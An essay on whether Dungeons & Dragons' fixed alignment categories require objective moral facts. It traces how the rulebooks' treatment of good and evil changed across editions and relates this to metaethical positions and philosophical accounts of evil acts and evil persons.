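# Does a fixed category of evil need objective moral facts? Moral realism, anti-realism and alignment systems in games

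## What is a fixed-alignment system, and what do moral realists and anti-realists disagree about?

In role-playing games, an alignment is a label for the moral outlook of a character or creature. The best-known alignment system is from Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game first published in 1974. Each player controls one character, such as a knight or a thief, and tells the others what that character does. A referee, called the Dungeon Master, describes the world, plays everyone else in it and rules on doubtful cases. Dice rolls determine whether a sword blow lands. The rulebooks specify much of the rest, including what a spell does, how much damage an ogre can take, and whether the ogre is good or evil.

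The label combines two scales. In the current rules, which Dungeons and Dragons Wiki's *Alignment (5e24)* reprints, one scale measures morality, from good to evil, and the other measures a creature's attitude to order, from lawful to chaotic. Each has a neutral middle. Players usually draw the nine combinations as a grid. The nicknames in this grid come from the game's third edition, whose alignment rules appear in Cayzle's *Alignment & Description*.

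| | Lawful | Neutral | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Lawful good ("Crusader") | Neutral good ("Benefactor") | Chaotic good ("Rebel") |
| Neutral | Lawful neutral ("Judge") | Neutral ("Undecided") | Chaotic neutral ("Free Spirit") |
| Evil | Lawful evil ("Dominator") | Neutral evil ("Malefactor") | Chaotic evil ("Destroyer") |

In the third-edition text, good characters respect life and make personal sacrifices to help others. Evil "implies hurting, oppressing, and killing others", whether from indifference, for sport or in the service of an evil god. Lawful characters tell the truth, keep their word and respect authority, while chaotic ones follow their consciences and resent orders. Law can mean closed-mindedness and chaos can mean recklessness, so the law–chaos scale does not rank characters morally. The two scales vary independently. D&D Beyond, the publisher's website, gives Robin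 Hood as the classic chaotic good character because he robs corrupt rulers to help the people they oppress. Its examples of lawful evil are dictators who impose tyrannical laws, and its example of chaotic evil is the Joker.

In the third-edition rules, "neutral" covers several kinds of creature. Most neutral people would not kill an innocent person but would not give up much for a stranger either. A few are neutral on principle and think that good and evil ought to balance. Animals are neutral because they have no capacity for right or wrong behaviour, even a tiger that eats people. (The 2014 rules, in the freely licensed extract known as the D&D SRD, have a separate label, "unaligned", for such creatures.) The third-edition text also does not rank the alignments. It calls each of the six that are not evil "the best alignment you can be", with a different reason each time, and each of the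 three evil ones, which are set aside for monsters and villains, "the most dangerous".

### What such a system can fix

A fixed-alignment system is a set of game rules that defines moral categories in advance, sorts characters or creatures into them, and attaches consequences to the sorting. Here, "Evil" means the property that the rules define and act on, and "evil" means moral evil in the ordinary sense. A creature could be Evil without being evil, or the other way round, which is easy to overlook because players use the same word for both.

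Defining, sorting and attaching consequences are separate jobs, and a game can do one of them strictly while it leaves another open.

Under the third-edition rules, Evil creatures "debase or destroy innocent life, whether for fun or profit". "Innocent" is itself a moral word, so a referee who applies this definition needs a prior view of who is innocent, even if most readers find the wording clear enough. A rule that counted anyone who strikes an unarmed person as Evil would require less judgement but would probably give worse answers. Other texts barely define Evil at all. The D&D Beyond article explains the alignments mostly through short sketches and examples, and one reader complained in the comments that it never addressed the basic question, "What is Good? Or Evil?"

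A verdict applies the category to a particular creature or act. For monsters, the rulebook prints a verdict beside the creature's name. The third-edition goblin entry on D&D Wiki is "Usually neutral evil", which allows exceptions. The 2014 rules on devils allow none, because a devil that stopped being lawful evil "would cease to be a devil". Under those same rules, though, a monster's printed alignment is a default that the referee may change. Players choose their own characters' alignments and are expected to roughly follow them, subject to the referee's judgment. Neverwinter Nights, a computer game that adapts the third-edition rules, has no referee, so the program tracks alignment. NWNWiki, a reference site for the game, describes a numerical good rating that stops at 100 and shifts during play.

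People who accept the same alignment system can still disagree about a character's alignment because they weigh the same conduct differently. D&D Beyond lists Astarion, a vampire in the computer game Baldur's Gate 3, as chaotic neutral at the start of the story because he mainly wants to stay free. Two readers objected that he is neutral evil, and one of them argued that craving freedom and power without caring who suffers is evil, however charming he is.

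Consequences are the effects that the rules attach to a verdict. The standard example is the paladin, a holy knight who must be lawful good. When Kerilstrasz (2013), in *Paladinhood.. what is the rulling?*, asked a players' forum how a paladin loses her status, another player quoted the third-edition rule: a paladin who "willfully commits an evil act" loses all her paladin spells and abilities. Dungeons and Dragons Wiki describes other effects: some spells depend on their target's alignment, one spell detects Evil, some professions are open only to certain alignments, and characters who draw their magic from a god must stay close to that god's alignment. The 2024 rules have largely dropped such consequences, and a player's choice of alignment now comes without "any specific mechanical effects", according to D&D Beyond.

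The paladin's rule specifies the exact penalty for an evil act, but the referee still has to decide whether a particular lie or killing was evil. A second player in the forum thread called the rules on paladins "pretty terrible" and advised the referee to write a looser code with the paladin's player.

### What the philosophers disagree about

Another reader of the D&D Beyond article thought it should have considered what follows from "a system of objective rather than subjective morality". Players often draw this contrast, but it combines several distinctions that philosophers separate, and those distinctions affect what a game's category of Evil presupposes.

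The debate between moral realists and anti-realists belongs to metaethics, the study of what people are doing when they call an act wrong and what could make them right. Ethics in the usual sense is about which acts are wrong. Nearly everyone in the debate would condemn someone who tortures prisoners, but they disagree about whether the sentence "torturing prisoners is evil" states a fact and, if it does, what sort of fact it is.

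According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of those claims are true. Realists answer yes to both. They disagree among themselves about what moral facts are like. Naturalists think "torturing prisoners is evil" reports a fact that fits within the world as science describes it, perhaps that torture causes immense suffering. Non-naturalists think it reports an equally real fact that can't be reduced to suffering or its social effects.

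G. E. Moore gave the classic argument for non-naturalism in 1903. He argued that whatever natural property a thing has, it still makes sense to ask whether the thing is good. The same seems to hold for evil. Someone can grant that torture causes suffering and still ask, without confusion, whether it is evil, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" can sensibly ask whether a triangle has three sides. Naturalists reply that competent speakers could once wonder whether water was H2O, although it was H2O all along, so a question can stay open even when only one property is involved. Moore's argument no longer counts as decisive, though some critics doubt that moral words work enough like "water" for the reply to succeed.

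An error theorist agrees with the realist that "torturing prisoners is evil" attributes a property to torture, but thinks the sentence is not true because nothing has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this to an atheist's view of "God loves you". The atheist understands the sentence but thinks the world lacks what would make it true. An error theorist may still hate torture and work to stop it.

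According to expressivists, someone who calls torturing prisoners evil is expressing disapproval of it, much as a groan expresses pain, rather than reporting anything. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements do not aim at truth. In A. J. Ayer's blunt early version, saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. This version has trouble with conditional sentences. A person can say "if torturing prisoners is evil, then ordering it is evil too" without expressing disapproval of anything, so the words must contribute something besides disapproval.

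Two other positions hold that moral claims can be true but that their truth depends on people. Subjectivists take "torturing prisoners is evil" to report that the speaker disapproves of torturing prisoners. This view is close to expressivism, but differs from it as saying "I am in pain" differs from groaning, because only a report can be false. Constructivists hold that torturing prisoners is evil because it violates principles that people would settle on through some proper procedure of reasoning or agreement. They disagree about the procedure, but agree that moral truths result from it rather than existing beforehand.

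The anti-realism entry classifies views of this kind as "non-objectivism" and explains the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon, and everyone could be wrong about that. It is also worth $1,000, but that depends on what people think, because it would be worth more if everyone came to value it more highly. Both are facts that a person can know.

Many arguments about alignment depend on moral relativism, which is a separate question from whether morality is objective. For a relativist, "torturing prisoners is evil" is true relative to one standard, such as the morality of a particular society, and may be false relative to another, with no standard privileged over the rest. The anti-realism entry treats relativism as the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral truth is not relative in this way, though many people treat it as the opposite of objectivity. Its example is a person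 who thinks that different castes have different duties because the universe is built that way, and who is therefore both a relativist and an objectivist. According to the same entry, many studies intended to measure ordinary people's belief in moral objectivity seem to have measured their belief in absolutism instead. When NWNWiki describes good and evil in Neverwinter Nights as "pre-defined, absolute concepts", the phrase rules out a different standard for each culture but leaves open whether the single standard reflects a moral fact or a decision by the game's designers.

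### Does realism require independence from minds?

Philosophers also disagree about whether "realism" requires objectivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism, realist accounts share the view that some moral claims are true, but only some add that moral facts are independent of human thought. The entry on anti-realism includes objectivity in the traditional definition and distinguishes two kinds of realism. Minimal realism is the view that moral claims purport to be true and that some of them are. Robust realism adds that the facts are objective. A constructivist is therefore a realist by the minimal definition and an anti-realist by the robust one. The robust definition is the useful one for asking whether a game needs *objective* moral facts, and it puts subjectivists and constructivists on the anti-realist side.

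When robust realists say that moral facts are independent of minds, they usually mean that nobody's opinion of torture, whether the torturer's or a whole society's, makes it evil or stops it from being evil. On this view, moral facts can still depend on minds in other ways. Torturing a prisoner is evil at least partly because of what the prisoner feels, and pain is mental. If every dependence on minds counted against objectivity, this example alone would refute robust realism.

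Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. A monist disagrees, and might think that only suffering counts in the end. A pluralist may find torture evil for both the pain and the humiliation, and deny that these are amounts of the same thing. Pluralism often comes up in discussions of moral realism, but it is compatible with both realism and anti-realism, because it doesn't settle whether values are objective facts. A realist can believe in several irreducible moral facts, and an expressivist can have several irreducible kinds of disapproval. Pluralism is a view about the substance of morality, while moral realism, as the realism entry puts it, "is not a particular substantive moral view".

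### The state of the argument

Perhaps the oldest argument against realism appeals to the depth of moral disagreement. Non-cognitivists explain this disagreement by differences in attitude, and error theorists by the absence of any facts that could bring the parties to agree. Realists answer that many moral disputes depend on ordinary facts, such as whether torture produces true confessions, and that self-interest distorts judgement about the rest. This seems a fair reply, but it would be stronger if realists agreed on how much disagreement would remain once everyone had the ordinary facts right.

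A harder challenge is that moral facts seem unnecessary to explain moral beliefs. A person's upbringing and culture would lead her to believe that torture is evil whether or not it was, so the supposed fact doesn't seem to help explain her belief. Some realists reply that moral facts do explain events, and point out that people naturally cite Hitler's depravity to explain what he did. Realists must also explain how an objective fact could place a practical demand on anyone. Non-objectivists can explain such demands more easily, since they think the demands come from human desires, practices or institutions. But they find it harder to preserve the conviction that the wrongness of slavery is more than a matter of taste or common social practice, and that a society which abolishes it has made progress by a standard it did not invent.

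Professional opinion leans toward moral realism but is far from unanimous. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, polled academic philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that 62.1 percent of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, 26.1 percent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 12.7 percent gave some other answer. The question as printed did not define either term.

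A more detailed question went to fewer people. Of the 1,024 who answered, 31.6 percent favoured naturalist realism, 26.6 percent non-naturalism, 20.8 percent constructivism, 10.6 percent expressivism and 5.3 percent error theory. The last three add up to about 37 percent, well above the 26 percent who favoured anti-realism when offered only the two labels. Perhaps some constructivists call themselves realists in the minimal sense. The figures aren't enough to establish this, because the two questions had different numbers of respondents and both let people choose more than one answer.

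### The captive goblin

Suppose a party of adventurers comes upon an abandoned goblin camp and captures the one goblin that stayed behind. It carries nothing stolen, no one in the nearest village recognises it, and the party knows of no crime it has committed. The game's rules classify it as Evil. The adventurers cannot easily take it with them, and they are afraid to let it go. May they kill it?

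The example works best with older rulebooks, which make goblins evil. Greyhawk Online's *Goblin* lists them as lawful evil in the first two editions and neutral evil from the third, and D&D SRD's *Goblin* still lists neutral evil for the 2014 rules. The current goblin warrior is chaotic neutral, according to Dungeons and Dragons Wiki's *Goblin Warrior (5e24)*, so a group using the newest rules has to imagine an individual goblin that is Evil. In the third edition, a goblin tribe includes as many noncombatants as fighters, so this captive may never have held a weapon.

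One of the adventurers is a paladin, who will lose her powers if she willfully commits an evil act. The rules that class the goblin as Evil also class the destruction of innocent life as Evil, but the definition leaves open whether a creature can be both Evil and innocent. The party's thief thinks the label decides the matter, while the paladin wants to know what the goblin has done.

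## What have the rulebooks said about whether good and evil are objective?

Whether good and evil are objective in Dungeons & Dragons depends on the edition. In the earliest rules, an alignment was a side in a war. In 1976 Gary Gygax, one of the game's two creators, wrote that people have to judge good and evil from some frame of reference. According to the 1989 rulebook, goodness has "no absolute values". In the next edition, good and evil are "objective states", and the current rules leave most of the question to each group. Despite these changes, the main rules have used the same nine alignments since 1978, except for the fourth edition of 2008, which had only five.

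### Sides in a war

Alignment comes from wargames, in which players command armies of miniature figures. *Chainmail* (1971), a set of rules for medieval battles that Gygax co-wrote, had a fantasy supplement that sorted creatures into Law, Neutral and Chaos. *The Changing Meaning of "Alignment" in OD&D* (2009) quotes the stated purpose of these lists as "a general guide for the wargamer designing orders of battle". They helped a player choose figures that could plausibly fight side by side. On this reading, Law and Chaos had no moral meaning and were simply sides in a battle, like Romans and Gauls in a game about the ancient world.

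*D&D Alignment System and System Misalignment* (2020), a history of the early rules, argues that Law and Chaos in the creature lists were other names for good and evil, because nearly all the creatures came from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and were divided into the two sides of its war.

Dave Arneson, the game's other creator, used the word "alignment" in Blackmoor, a campaign he started around the end of 1970 that became the prototype of Dungeons & Dragons. He planned its third year as a war between "the Good Guys and the Bad Guys", and gave each region of the map an alignment for each season of the fighting. Good Guys took prisoners, paid their taxes and went on missions for the king, while Bad Guys handed their loot to their leader, almost never took prisoners and betrayed one another when they could. On mixed expeditions, everyone had to try to kill the neutrals, who lacked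 "Purity".

Under the first Dungeons & Dragons rules, published in 1974, each player decided "what stance the character will take": Law, Neutrality or Chaos. The rules repeated the *Chainmail* lists with additions, including "Evil High Priests" on the side of Chaos. Some creatures were listed under more than one stance, and humans were listed under all three.

None of this needs a theory of morality. Whether a soldier fights for Rome is an ordinary fact about the soldier, which an error theorist can establish as easily as a realist. The moral names suggest that one side deserved to win, but the rules worked equally well for a player who thought the names were propaganda.

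### Gygax's frame of reference

By 1976 many referees took "chaotic" to mean evil and "lawful" to mean good. Gygax (1976), in *The Meaning of Law and Chaos in Dungeons & Dragons*, admitted that his own wording had encouraged them. He recalled that when he wrote the first rules, the words in each pair had "meant just about the same thing in my mind", though he had not considered them synonyms. He now separated law from good and chaos from evil, because a dictatorship's strict laws may be cruel and a disorderly creature may be friendly and honest. This gave him five alignments, each with a typical member: lawful good (the paladin), chaotic good (elves), lawful evil (the vampire), chaotic evil (the demon) and neutral (elementals).

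He then said that law and chaos have fixed ultimate meanings, order and disorder, but that good and evil are "not absolutes" and anyone who judges them needs "a frame of reference, some ethos". He added that his own ethos had influenced where he placed the creatures on his chart. A referee with a different ethos could presumably place the vampire elsewhere on the same chart.

The article also explains how to track a character's alignment on a graph with law and chaos along one axis and good and evil along the other. A lawful good character starts at the centre of the lawful good area. After each week of game time, the referee moves the character according to its actions, using graded lists of words as a guide. "Harmless", "friendly" and "beneficial" mark increasing degrees of good, and "unpleasant", "injurious" and "wicked" mark increasing degrees of evil. Gygax conceded that the adjustments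 were often subjective. A character can make up for a bad act with "counter-deeds", and *The Changing Meaning of "Alignment" in OD&D* gives a first-hand recollection of players who performed equal and opposite deeds to stay neutral.

A paladin has less room. If she leaves a marked area of the graph, she must immediately seek a divine quest or receive divine intervention, or she loses her status forever. A character who strictly follows any alignment except neutrality eventually moves off the graph and into another plane of existence, a separate world associated with that alignment.

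Gygax may have been a relativist about good and evil, or he may have meant only that each referee must tell the players what the words mean in that game. *The Changing Meaning of "Alignment" in OD&D* calls the sentence "quite a bombshell", but its writer leaned towards the second, milder interpretation when replying to readers. To me, the phrase "not absolutes" seems to favour relativism, but Gygax never wrote that one ethos was as good as another.

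One reader objected that relativism was incompatible with the rest of the game. He argued that good and evil have to be absolute once the rules assign Hell to lawful evil and give every god an alignment. Another replied that nobody can work out from a devil's alignment which acts are evil, so a paladin would still not know whether to kill a baby orc. The reply seems right. Gygax's article supports it by including both the planes and the frame of reference, since an ethos could determine which acts move a character towards which plane.

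Gygax also drew too sharp a contrast between the two scales. His words for increasing lawfulness run from reliability through "principled" to "righteous", and people who disagree about morality will disagree about who is righteous.

### From sides to conduct

The introductory Basic Set of 1977, which Holmes edited, used Gygax's five alignments. A referee who thought a character had stopped following its declared alignment could change the alignment and take away experience points, which make a character more powerful. The example was "a 'good' character who kills or tortures a prisoner". A good adventurer who killed the captive goblin would therefore risk the penalty, but the thief would not, because the same passage makes all thieves neutral.

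*D&D Alignment System and System Misalignment* points out that characters also earned experience points by killing monsters and taking treasure. The rules therefore rewarded plunder but penalized good characters for some of it.

Holmes himself disliked the expanded alignments. In 1981 he wrote that Gygax surely had some idea of what "chaotic good" meant, just as Buddha knew what he meant by nirvana, but that neither idea was clear to Holmes. He preferred that year's new Basic Set, edited by Moldvay, which went back to Law, Neutrality and Chaos. The main line of the game had already moved to nine alignments, which Gygax's 1978 *Players Handbook* set out and matched to the planes.

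Gygax's *Dungeon Masters Guide* of 1979 defined good more specifically. Its tenets were "creature rights", which gave every creature a claim to life, a degree of freedom and a chance of happiness. Evil means disregarding rights and happiness and considering only one's purpose. These are claims about what is good, but they don't settle what makes them true. A realist could accept creature rights as moral facts, while a referee who had read the 1976 article could accept them as the ethos Gygax had chosen for his game.

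### "No absolute values"

The second edition's *Player's Handbook* (1989) brought the denial of absolutes into the rulebook itself. It says that good characters try to be honest, charitable and forthright, though nobody manages it all the time, and that "goodness has no absolute values". According to the handbook, people commonly accept some things as good, such as helping those in need and protecting the weak, but cultures interpret good and evil in their own ways.

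That passage claims both that cultures disagree about what is good and that goodness has no absolute values. The first claim is true, but it does not establish the second, which is much stronger. A realist can accept that cultures disagree about goodness, just as they have disagreed about the shape of the earth. Someone could also read the passage as practical advice to referees who want to invent societies with unfamiliar customs.

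The same handbook describes neutral characters as believing "in the ultimate balance of forces". A November editorial in the game's magazine, *Dragon* (1990), complained that this was not very specific, and that a character who kept changing sides to preserve the balance would have a short career. The handbook's denial of absolute values makes the problem worse. Suppose two neutral characters from cultures with different ideas of good see the same war, and the side one considers good is the side the other considers evil. If each joins the side that seems to be losing, they could end up fighting each other for the sake of balance, and the handbook's account of goodness gives no reason to think that either has misjudged it.

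### Renaud's bundles of traits

In the same issue of *Dragon*, J. R. Renaud's *Making Law Out of Chaos* proposed removing morality from alignment, for people who still used the first-edition rules. Renaud thought that most players treated an alignment as a moral code for a character to try to follow. He thought this was a mistake because morality and ethics are "completely subjective matters". For every person who considers himself moral, he wrote, someone else thinks him "a scandalous brute". A player who sincerely believes that a character is acting well will therefore come into conflict with a referee who disagrees.

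His remedy was to treat each alignment as a label for a set of personality traits. Lawful good characters are friendly, courteous, scrupulous, trustworthy and loyal, among other things, and chaotic evil ones are violent, capricious, deceitful and unreliable. Each description ends with how such a character values life. Characters don't need to have every trait to the same degree. A lawful good character may be more or less generous, for example, but should not be downright stingy.

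This could help in play, because two people who disagree about whether a knight is good may quickly agree that he is loyal and courteous. But many of the traits are themselves moral. People who disagree about whether an execution was good may also disagree about whether it was cruel, and if disagreement makes "good" subjective, it should make "cruel" subjective too. Renaud left out "ethical" and "unethical" because he thought they could apply to characters of any alignment. His list for neutral evil still includes "wicked", "corrupt" and "immoral", so a referee using it still has to make moral judgements.

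His explanation of why the game has alignments raises a larger difficulty. He wrote in *Dragon*: "Good, evil, law, and chaos exist as universal balancing forces". Without all four, he said, people could not make moral choices, and there would be no measure for rewarding virtue or atoning for sin in the afterlife. It is hard to see how subjective labels for personality traits could supply that measure.

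Renaud may have meant that the forces exist in the game world, while the subjective judgements belong to the people around the table. A group of subjectivists can imagine a universe with a force of good in it. He also wrote that the multiverse, the game's collection of worlds, is neither good nor evil, and that its creatures' choices create the conditions in each place, which makes the forces sound less like a moral law. But he never distinguished the forces from the players' judgements, and doing so would not fully solve the proposal's problems. If a force of good rewards some acts and not others, the players need to know which ones, and a list of traits will settle only some cases.

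Renaud declined to give a general rule on mercy killing. He thought that people usually accept putting a suffering animal out of its misery, and that doing the same for a person would count as good "maybe, but not very often". He left the decision to the referee, whom he asked above all to be consistent. The referee therefore still had to make some moral judgements, although the traits had reduced the need for them.

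### "Objective states, not just opinions"

The third edition (2000) affirms that good and evil are objective in a passage of *Alignment & Description* about people who are neutral on principle. "While acknowledging that good and evil are objective states, not just opinions", they maintain that the proper place for people, or at least for themselves, is a balance between the two. The passage describes what some characters believe, but a person can only acknowledge something that is true, so the word "acknowledging" commits the rulebook to objectivity as well.

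Their commitments are less clear. These characters accept that good is objective and still think a person should be halfway between good and evil. If "good" meant whatever a person ought to be, their position would be nearly contradictory. It makes more sense if Good and Evil are real properties of creatures in the game world, and a creature can still ask which to prefer. An error theorist could accept this, agreeing that the goblin is objectively Evil as the rules define the word while denying that anything is morally evil.

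Other passages come closer to philosophical moral realism. A chaotic good character has a moral compass which, "although good, may not agree with that of society", so a whole society can be mistaken about what is good. But the same text describes some committed neutrals as seeing good and evil as "prejudices", a word that doesn't fit objective states well.

The most explicit statement of realism appears in OSRIC, Matthew Finch and Stewart Marshall's 2006 re-creation of the first-edition rules. According to its chapter *Alignment*, the requirements of alignment are "objective reality" and do not depend on a person's culture. Its example is a barbarian whose society kills the weak. The culture is evil, and so is he if he goes along with the practice, even though his people consider it necessary. Evil leaves a stain on a person's soul, which magic can detect.

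OSRIC is better evidence of how its two designers, Finch and Marshall, understood the first edition than of what Gygax meant in 1978. Its descriptions of the nine alignments also come largely from the third edition, often word for word, including nicknames such as "Crusader" and "Destroyer". Finch and Marshall could add a much stronger claim about morality to those descriptions without changing what a lawful good character does.

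### A guide to playing a character

The fifth edition (2014) went back to saying little about whether good and evil are objective. According to its *Alignment* rules, a creature's alignment "broadly describes its moral and personal attitudes". The third edition defined alignment in almost the same words, but the fifth leaves out the remark about objective states. Under these rules, lawful good creatures "can be counted on to do the right thing as expected by society". That could mean that society expects people to do what is right, or that society's expectations make it right.

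A D&D Beyond article on the 2024 revision describes a lawful good character as feeling a duty to do "what society considers to be the right thing", with compassion for others. This describes the character's motives and leaves open whether society is right. The article tells players to treat alignment as a description of what a character does rather than a limit on what they can do. For example, Edgin, the hero of the film *Dungeons & Dragons: Honor Among Thieves*, begins as lawful good in a benevolent order, becomes roughly chaotic neutral when he abandons its code for profit, and ends up chaotic good. For referees, a monster's alignment suggests how it will first treat the party. The article advises players who want an evil character to talk to the referee first, mainly so that the character does not spoil the game for everyone else.

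Good and evil remain part of the game's universe, however. The 2024 *Dungeon Master's Guide* still explains how alignment appears in the planes, and the article calls the Abyss, where demons come from, the embodiment of "all things perverse and gruesome". *Alignment in D&D*, a column on the news site EN World, calls alignment "a universal cosmic truth" across the game's worlds and also "sort of a stupid rule".

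An earlier article on D&D Beyond presents these as two approaches a group can choose between. In one, alignment describes a character's outlook and can change with the character's choices. In the other, alignment is a cosmic force, and the creatures of the Nine Hells and their counterparts in the heavenly plane of Elysium "are, and always will be, the definition of good and evil". One reader saw no need to choose, since a devil could be evil by nature while a human's alignment reflected the human's choices.

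Even under the cosmic approach, the article advises referees to define good and evil for their own worlds and tell the players, because published settings differ. In Dragonlance, the gods of good protect mortals' ability to make their own moral choices, and the gods of evil encourage people to put their desires above the community's needs. In Exandria, the good gods protect the sanctity of life and the evil ones embrace destruction. A tyrant who saved lives by taking away everyone's freedom might look evil in Dragonlance but much less so in Exandria. The article also suggests replacing good and evil with another pair of forces, such as joy and grief, or dropping alignment if it does not improve the game.

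### The same rules under different theories

The paladin offers the clearest comparison between editions. In Gygax's 1976 article, good and evil depend on an ethos, and a paladin loses her status if her acts take her too far from lawful good and she fails to make amends. In the third edition, good and evil are objective states, and she loses her powers if she willfully commits an evil act. The penalties differ in detail, but both depend on a referee's judgment of what she did. If she kills a goblin, one referee may believe he is applying his own ethos and another that he is reporting a moral fact. Both can ask whether the goblin was a helpless prisoner, decide that killing it was evil, and take away the same powers.

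A group's use of the category therefore does not determine its metaethical view. An observer could not tell from the two referees' rulings which one was the realist.

The theories would lead to different judgments of OSRIC's barbarian. A referee who read the 1989 handbook as telling him to judge people by their own cultures might not count the barbarian as evil at all. But this disagreement is between relativism and absolutism, and a referee does not need objective moral facts to side with OSRIC. He can decide that in his world killing the weak is Evil in every culture.

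These sentences are too loose to support an exact theory. Gygax denied that good and evil were absolute, and the third edition affirmed that they were objective, but those claims do not quite contradict each other. The 1989 handbook, which says goodness has no absolute values, directly contradicts OSRIC, which says morality does not depend on culture. Game designers wrote these sentences to make a rule usable, and Gygax mainly wanted referees to stop confusing chaos with evil. The designers could be imprecise about the status of good and evil because the rest of the rules worked whichever answer they gave.

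The thief would probably prefer the third edition, because it lets him insist that the goblin's evil is more than an opinion. He would still have to show that being Evil makes it acceptable to kill a prisoner. The 1977 rules suggest that it does not, since they use killing a prisoner as their example of how a good character goes wrong.

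## Is it acts, characters or whole kinds of creature that are evil?

Under the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, acts, individual characters and whole kinds of creature can all be evil. A paladin loses her powers for one evil act, a tyrant's evil alignment describes his outlook, and a devil is evil because of the kind of creature it is. Philosophers usually treat acts and persons separately, and they disagree about which to define first. They have written much less about kinds, since there is no clear real-world example of a species that is evil from birth.

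The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) separates a broad sense of "evil" from a narrow one. The broad sense covers anything bad, including a toothache or a harmless lie, while the narrow sense covers only the most despicable acts and people. Evil in the game falls between the two. Under the fifth-edition rules, neutral evil creatures do whatever they can get away with, without compassion or qualms. That describes a petty swindler as well as a mass murderer, and few people would call the swindler evil in the narrow sense.

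### Evil acts

The philosopher Claudia Card began with atrocities such as the Holocaust and the My Lai massacre, because nobody seriously disputes that they were evil. Her 2002 definition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Atrocity Paradigm* quotes in full, describes an evil as a reasonably foreseeable harm that someone culpably inflicts or tolerates, and that deprives others, or seriously risks depriving them, of the basics of a tolerable life or a decent death. Those basics include food, clean water and freedom from severe suffering.

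Card's definition of evil does not mention motive. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) that wrongdoing can be negligent, reckless or merely callous, and that harm separates evil from other wrongdoing. An official who lets a province starve to balance his accounts can therefore do evil without hating anyone.

In 2010 Card replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable" in her definition of evil, and *Confronting Evils*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises a problem with the new wording. Suppose captors enslave prisoners of war because the only alternative is to kill them. Card describes this as tolerating an evil. But if the captors have a good excuse, her definition implies that the enslavement is not an evil. If it is an evil anyway, then intolerable harm is enough by itself to make something an evil. The same problem could arise in a game when adventurers hold a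 captive they dare not release.

Luke Russell thinks evil acts are simply extreme wrongs. He defines an evil act as a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one victim and for which the wrongdoer is fully culpable (quoted in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' *Being Evil*). He also includes acts suitably connected to such harm, even if the harm never happens. For example, someone who tries to blow up a crowded room but is stopped by the police still does evil.

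Todd Calder thinks that evil differs in kind from other wrongdoing. Much of his dispute with Russell is about what a difference in kind requires. On the stricter test, all evil acts must share some property that no ordinary wrong has. Hillel Steiner proposed that this property is the wrongdoer's pleasure, but people can enjoy telling a white lie. Calder argues for a looser test, on which two concepts differ in kind if they do not share all their essential properties. He says an evildoer must intend significant harm, whereas a person can wrongly lie or cheat without intending to harm anyone. In later work he also counts as evildoers people who want something that cannot happen without the harm, if their goal is not worth that harm. This could include the official with the starving province.

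The disagreement matters less to a game than one might expect. A computer game that keeps a running moral score could turn a character Evil after a hundred petty thefts. Russell and Calder both require serious harm to a victim, so neither would say that the thefts add up to an evil act. Such a score therefore doesn't measure evil in the narrow sense.

None of these definitions requires objective moral facts. Realists and expressivists can both use them, and an error theorist can use them to explain what people mistakenly believe when they call a massacre evil.

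### Evil persons

According to Russell, most people who do something evil are not evil people. He calls people evil only if they have a strong and firmly fixed disposition to do evil when free to do as they like. The last condition is a response to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers obeyed a researcher's instructions to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Most people would count as evil if being disposed to do evil under that sort of pressure were enough.

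Russell requires the disposition to be fixed because he thinks evil people are nearly beyond reform. Calder doubts this requirement. He imagines Darlene, who has a fixed disposition to perform evil acts, and Geoff, who is also disposed to perform them but is too capricious to have any fixed dispositions. It is hard to see why only Darlene should count as evil.

Daniel Haybron's rival account starts with persons rather than acts. In *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, he contrasts people who have some vice to an extreme degree with people who are vicious through and through and have no "good side", and he thinks evil people are the second sort. Their feelings and motives count as well as their conduct, so a sadist too cowardly to hurt anyone can still be evil, whereas an account based only on a disposition to act would not count him as evil.

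Haybron's standard seems too demanding. Calder's counterexample is Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun but shows real compassion for the elderly. Most people would call Bob evil despite this good side. The standard also fits the game badly. Lawful evil creatures are supposed to respect a code of tradition, loyalty or order, and a hobgoblin that would die for its comrades has at least one apparent virtue. Russell accepts that evil people can be brave and loyal, since those traits can help them achieve terrible things.

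Both accounts imply that someone can be evil before doing any evil. Russell's example is a killer who broods for years before a single attack. A rulebook could therefore classify a creature as evil before it has harmed anyone, as long as the label accurately describes that creature's character. If the label describes only what is usual for its kind, we can only guess whether the individual is evil.

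### Should people stop using the concept?

In *Deliver us from Evil*, Phillip Cole argues that philosophers should give up theories of evil people because these theories explain nothing and encourage cruelty. He had set out to write a book showing that human beings can want others to suffer purely for the sake of it, but after studying child murderers, torturers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he concluded that he could make no sense of the idea.

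Cole's first argument is mainly a response to Eve Garrard, who holds that evildoers are blind to overwhelming reasons against what they do. Someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean, for instance, may not see the child's danger as any reason to act. Garrard thinks that calling his conduct evil partly explains it, by attributing this blindness to him. Cole replies that the explanation comes entirely from the blindness, and that the word "evil" adds nothing to it.

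His second argument is that once people use the word "evil" to see an enemy as a monster, they no longer feel a need to negotiate with him or understand him. Russell accepts that calling someone an evil person, in his sense, means giving up on reforming them. Matthew Kramer goes further and argues that a community has a duty to execute the perpetrators of the most extreme crimes. Cole would rather study the conditions that produce atrocities. He points out that many fighters in the Congo were child soldiers who had suffered extreme trauma, and that such children can recover, though recovery is slow and expensive.

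Defenders of the concept reply that ordinary people use it competently, often without any religious belief. Garrard and McNaughton take this view and think that "evil" picks out a property distinct from even extreme wrongness. They compare it with words like "cruel" and "courageous", which people regularly use to explain conduct. Cole answers that Garrard's theory implies far more about a person's psychology than these everyday words do. Card replied to the charge that the concept is dangerous by arguing that people abuse "right" and "wrong" too, and nobody proposes to abandon those.

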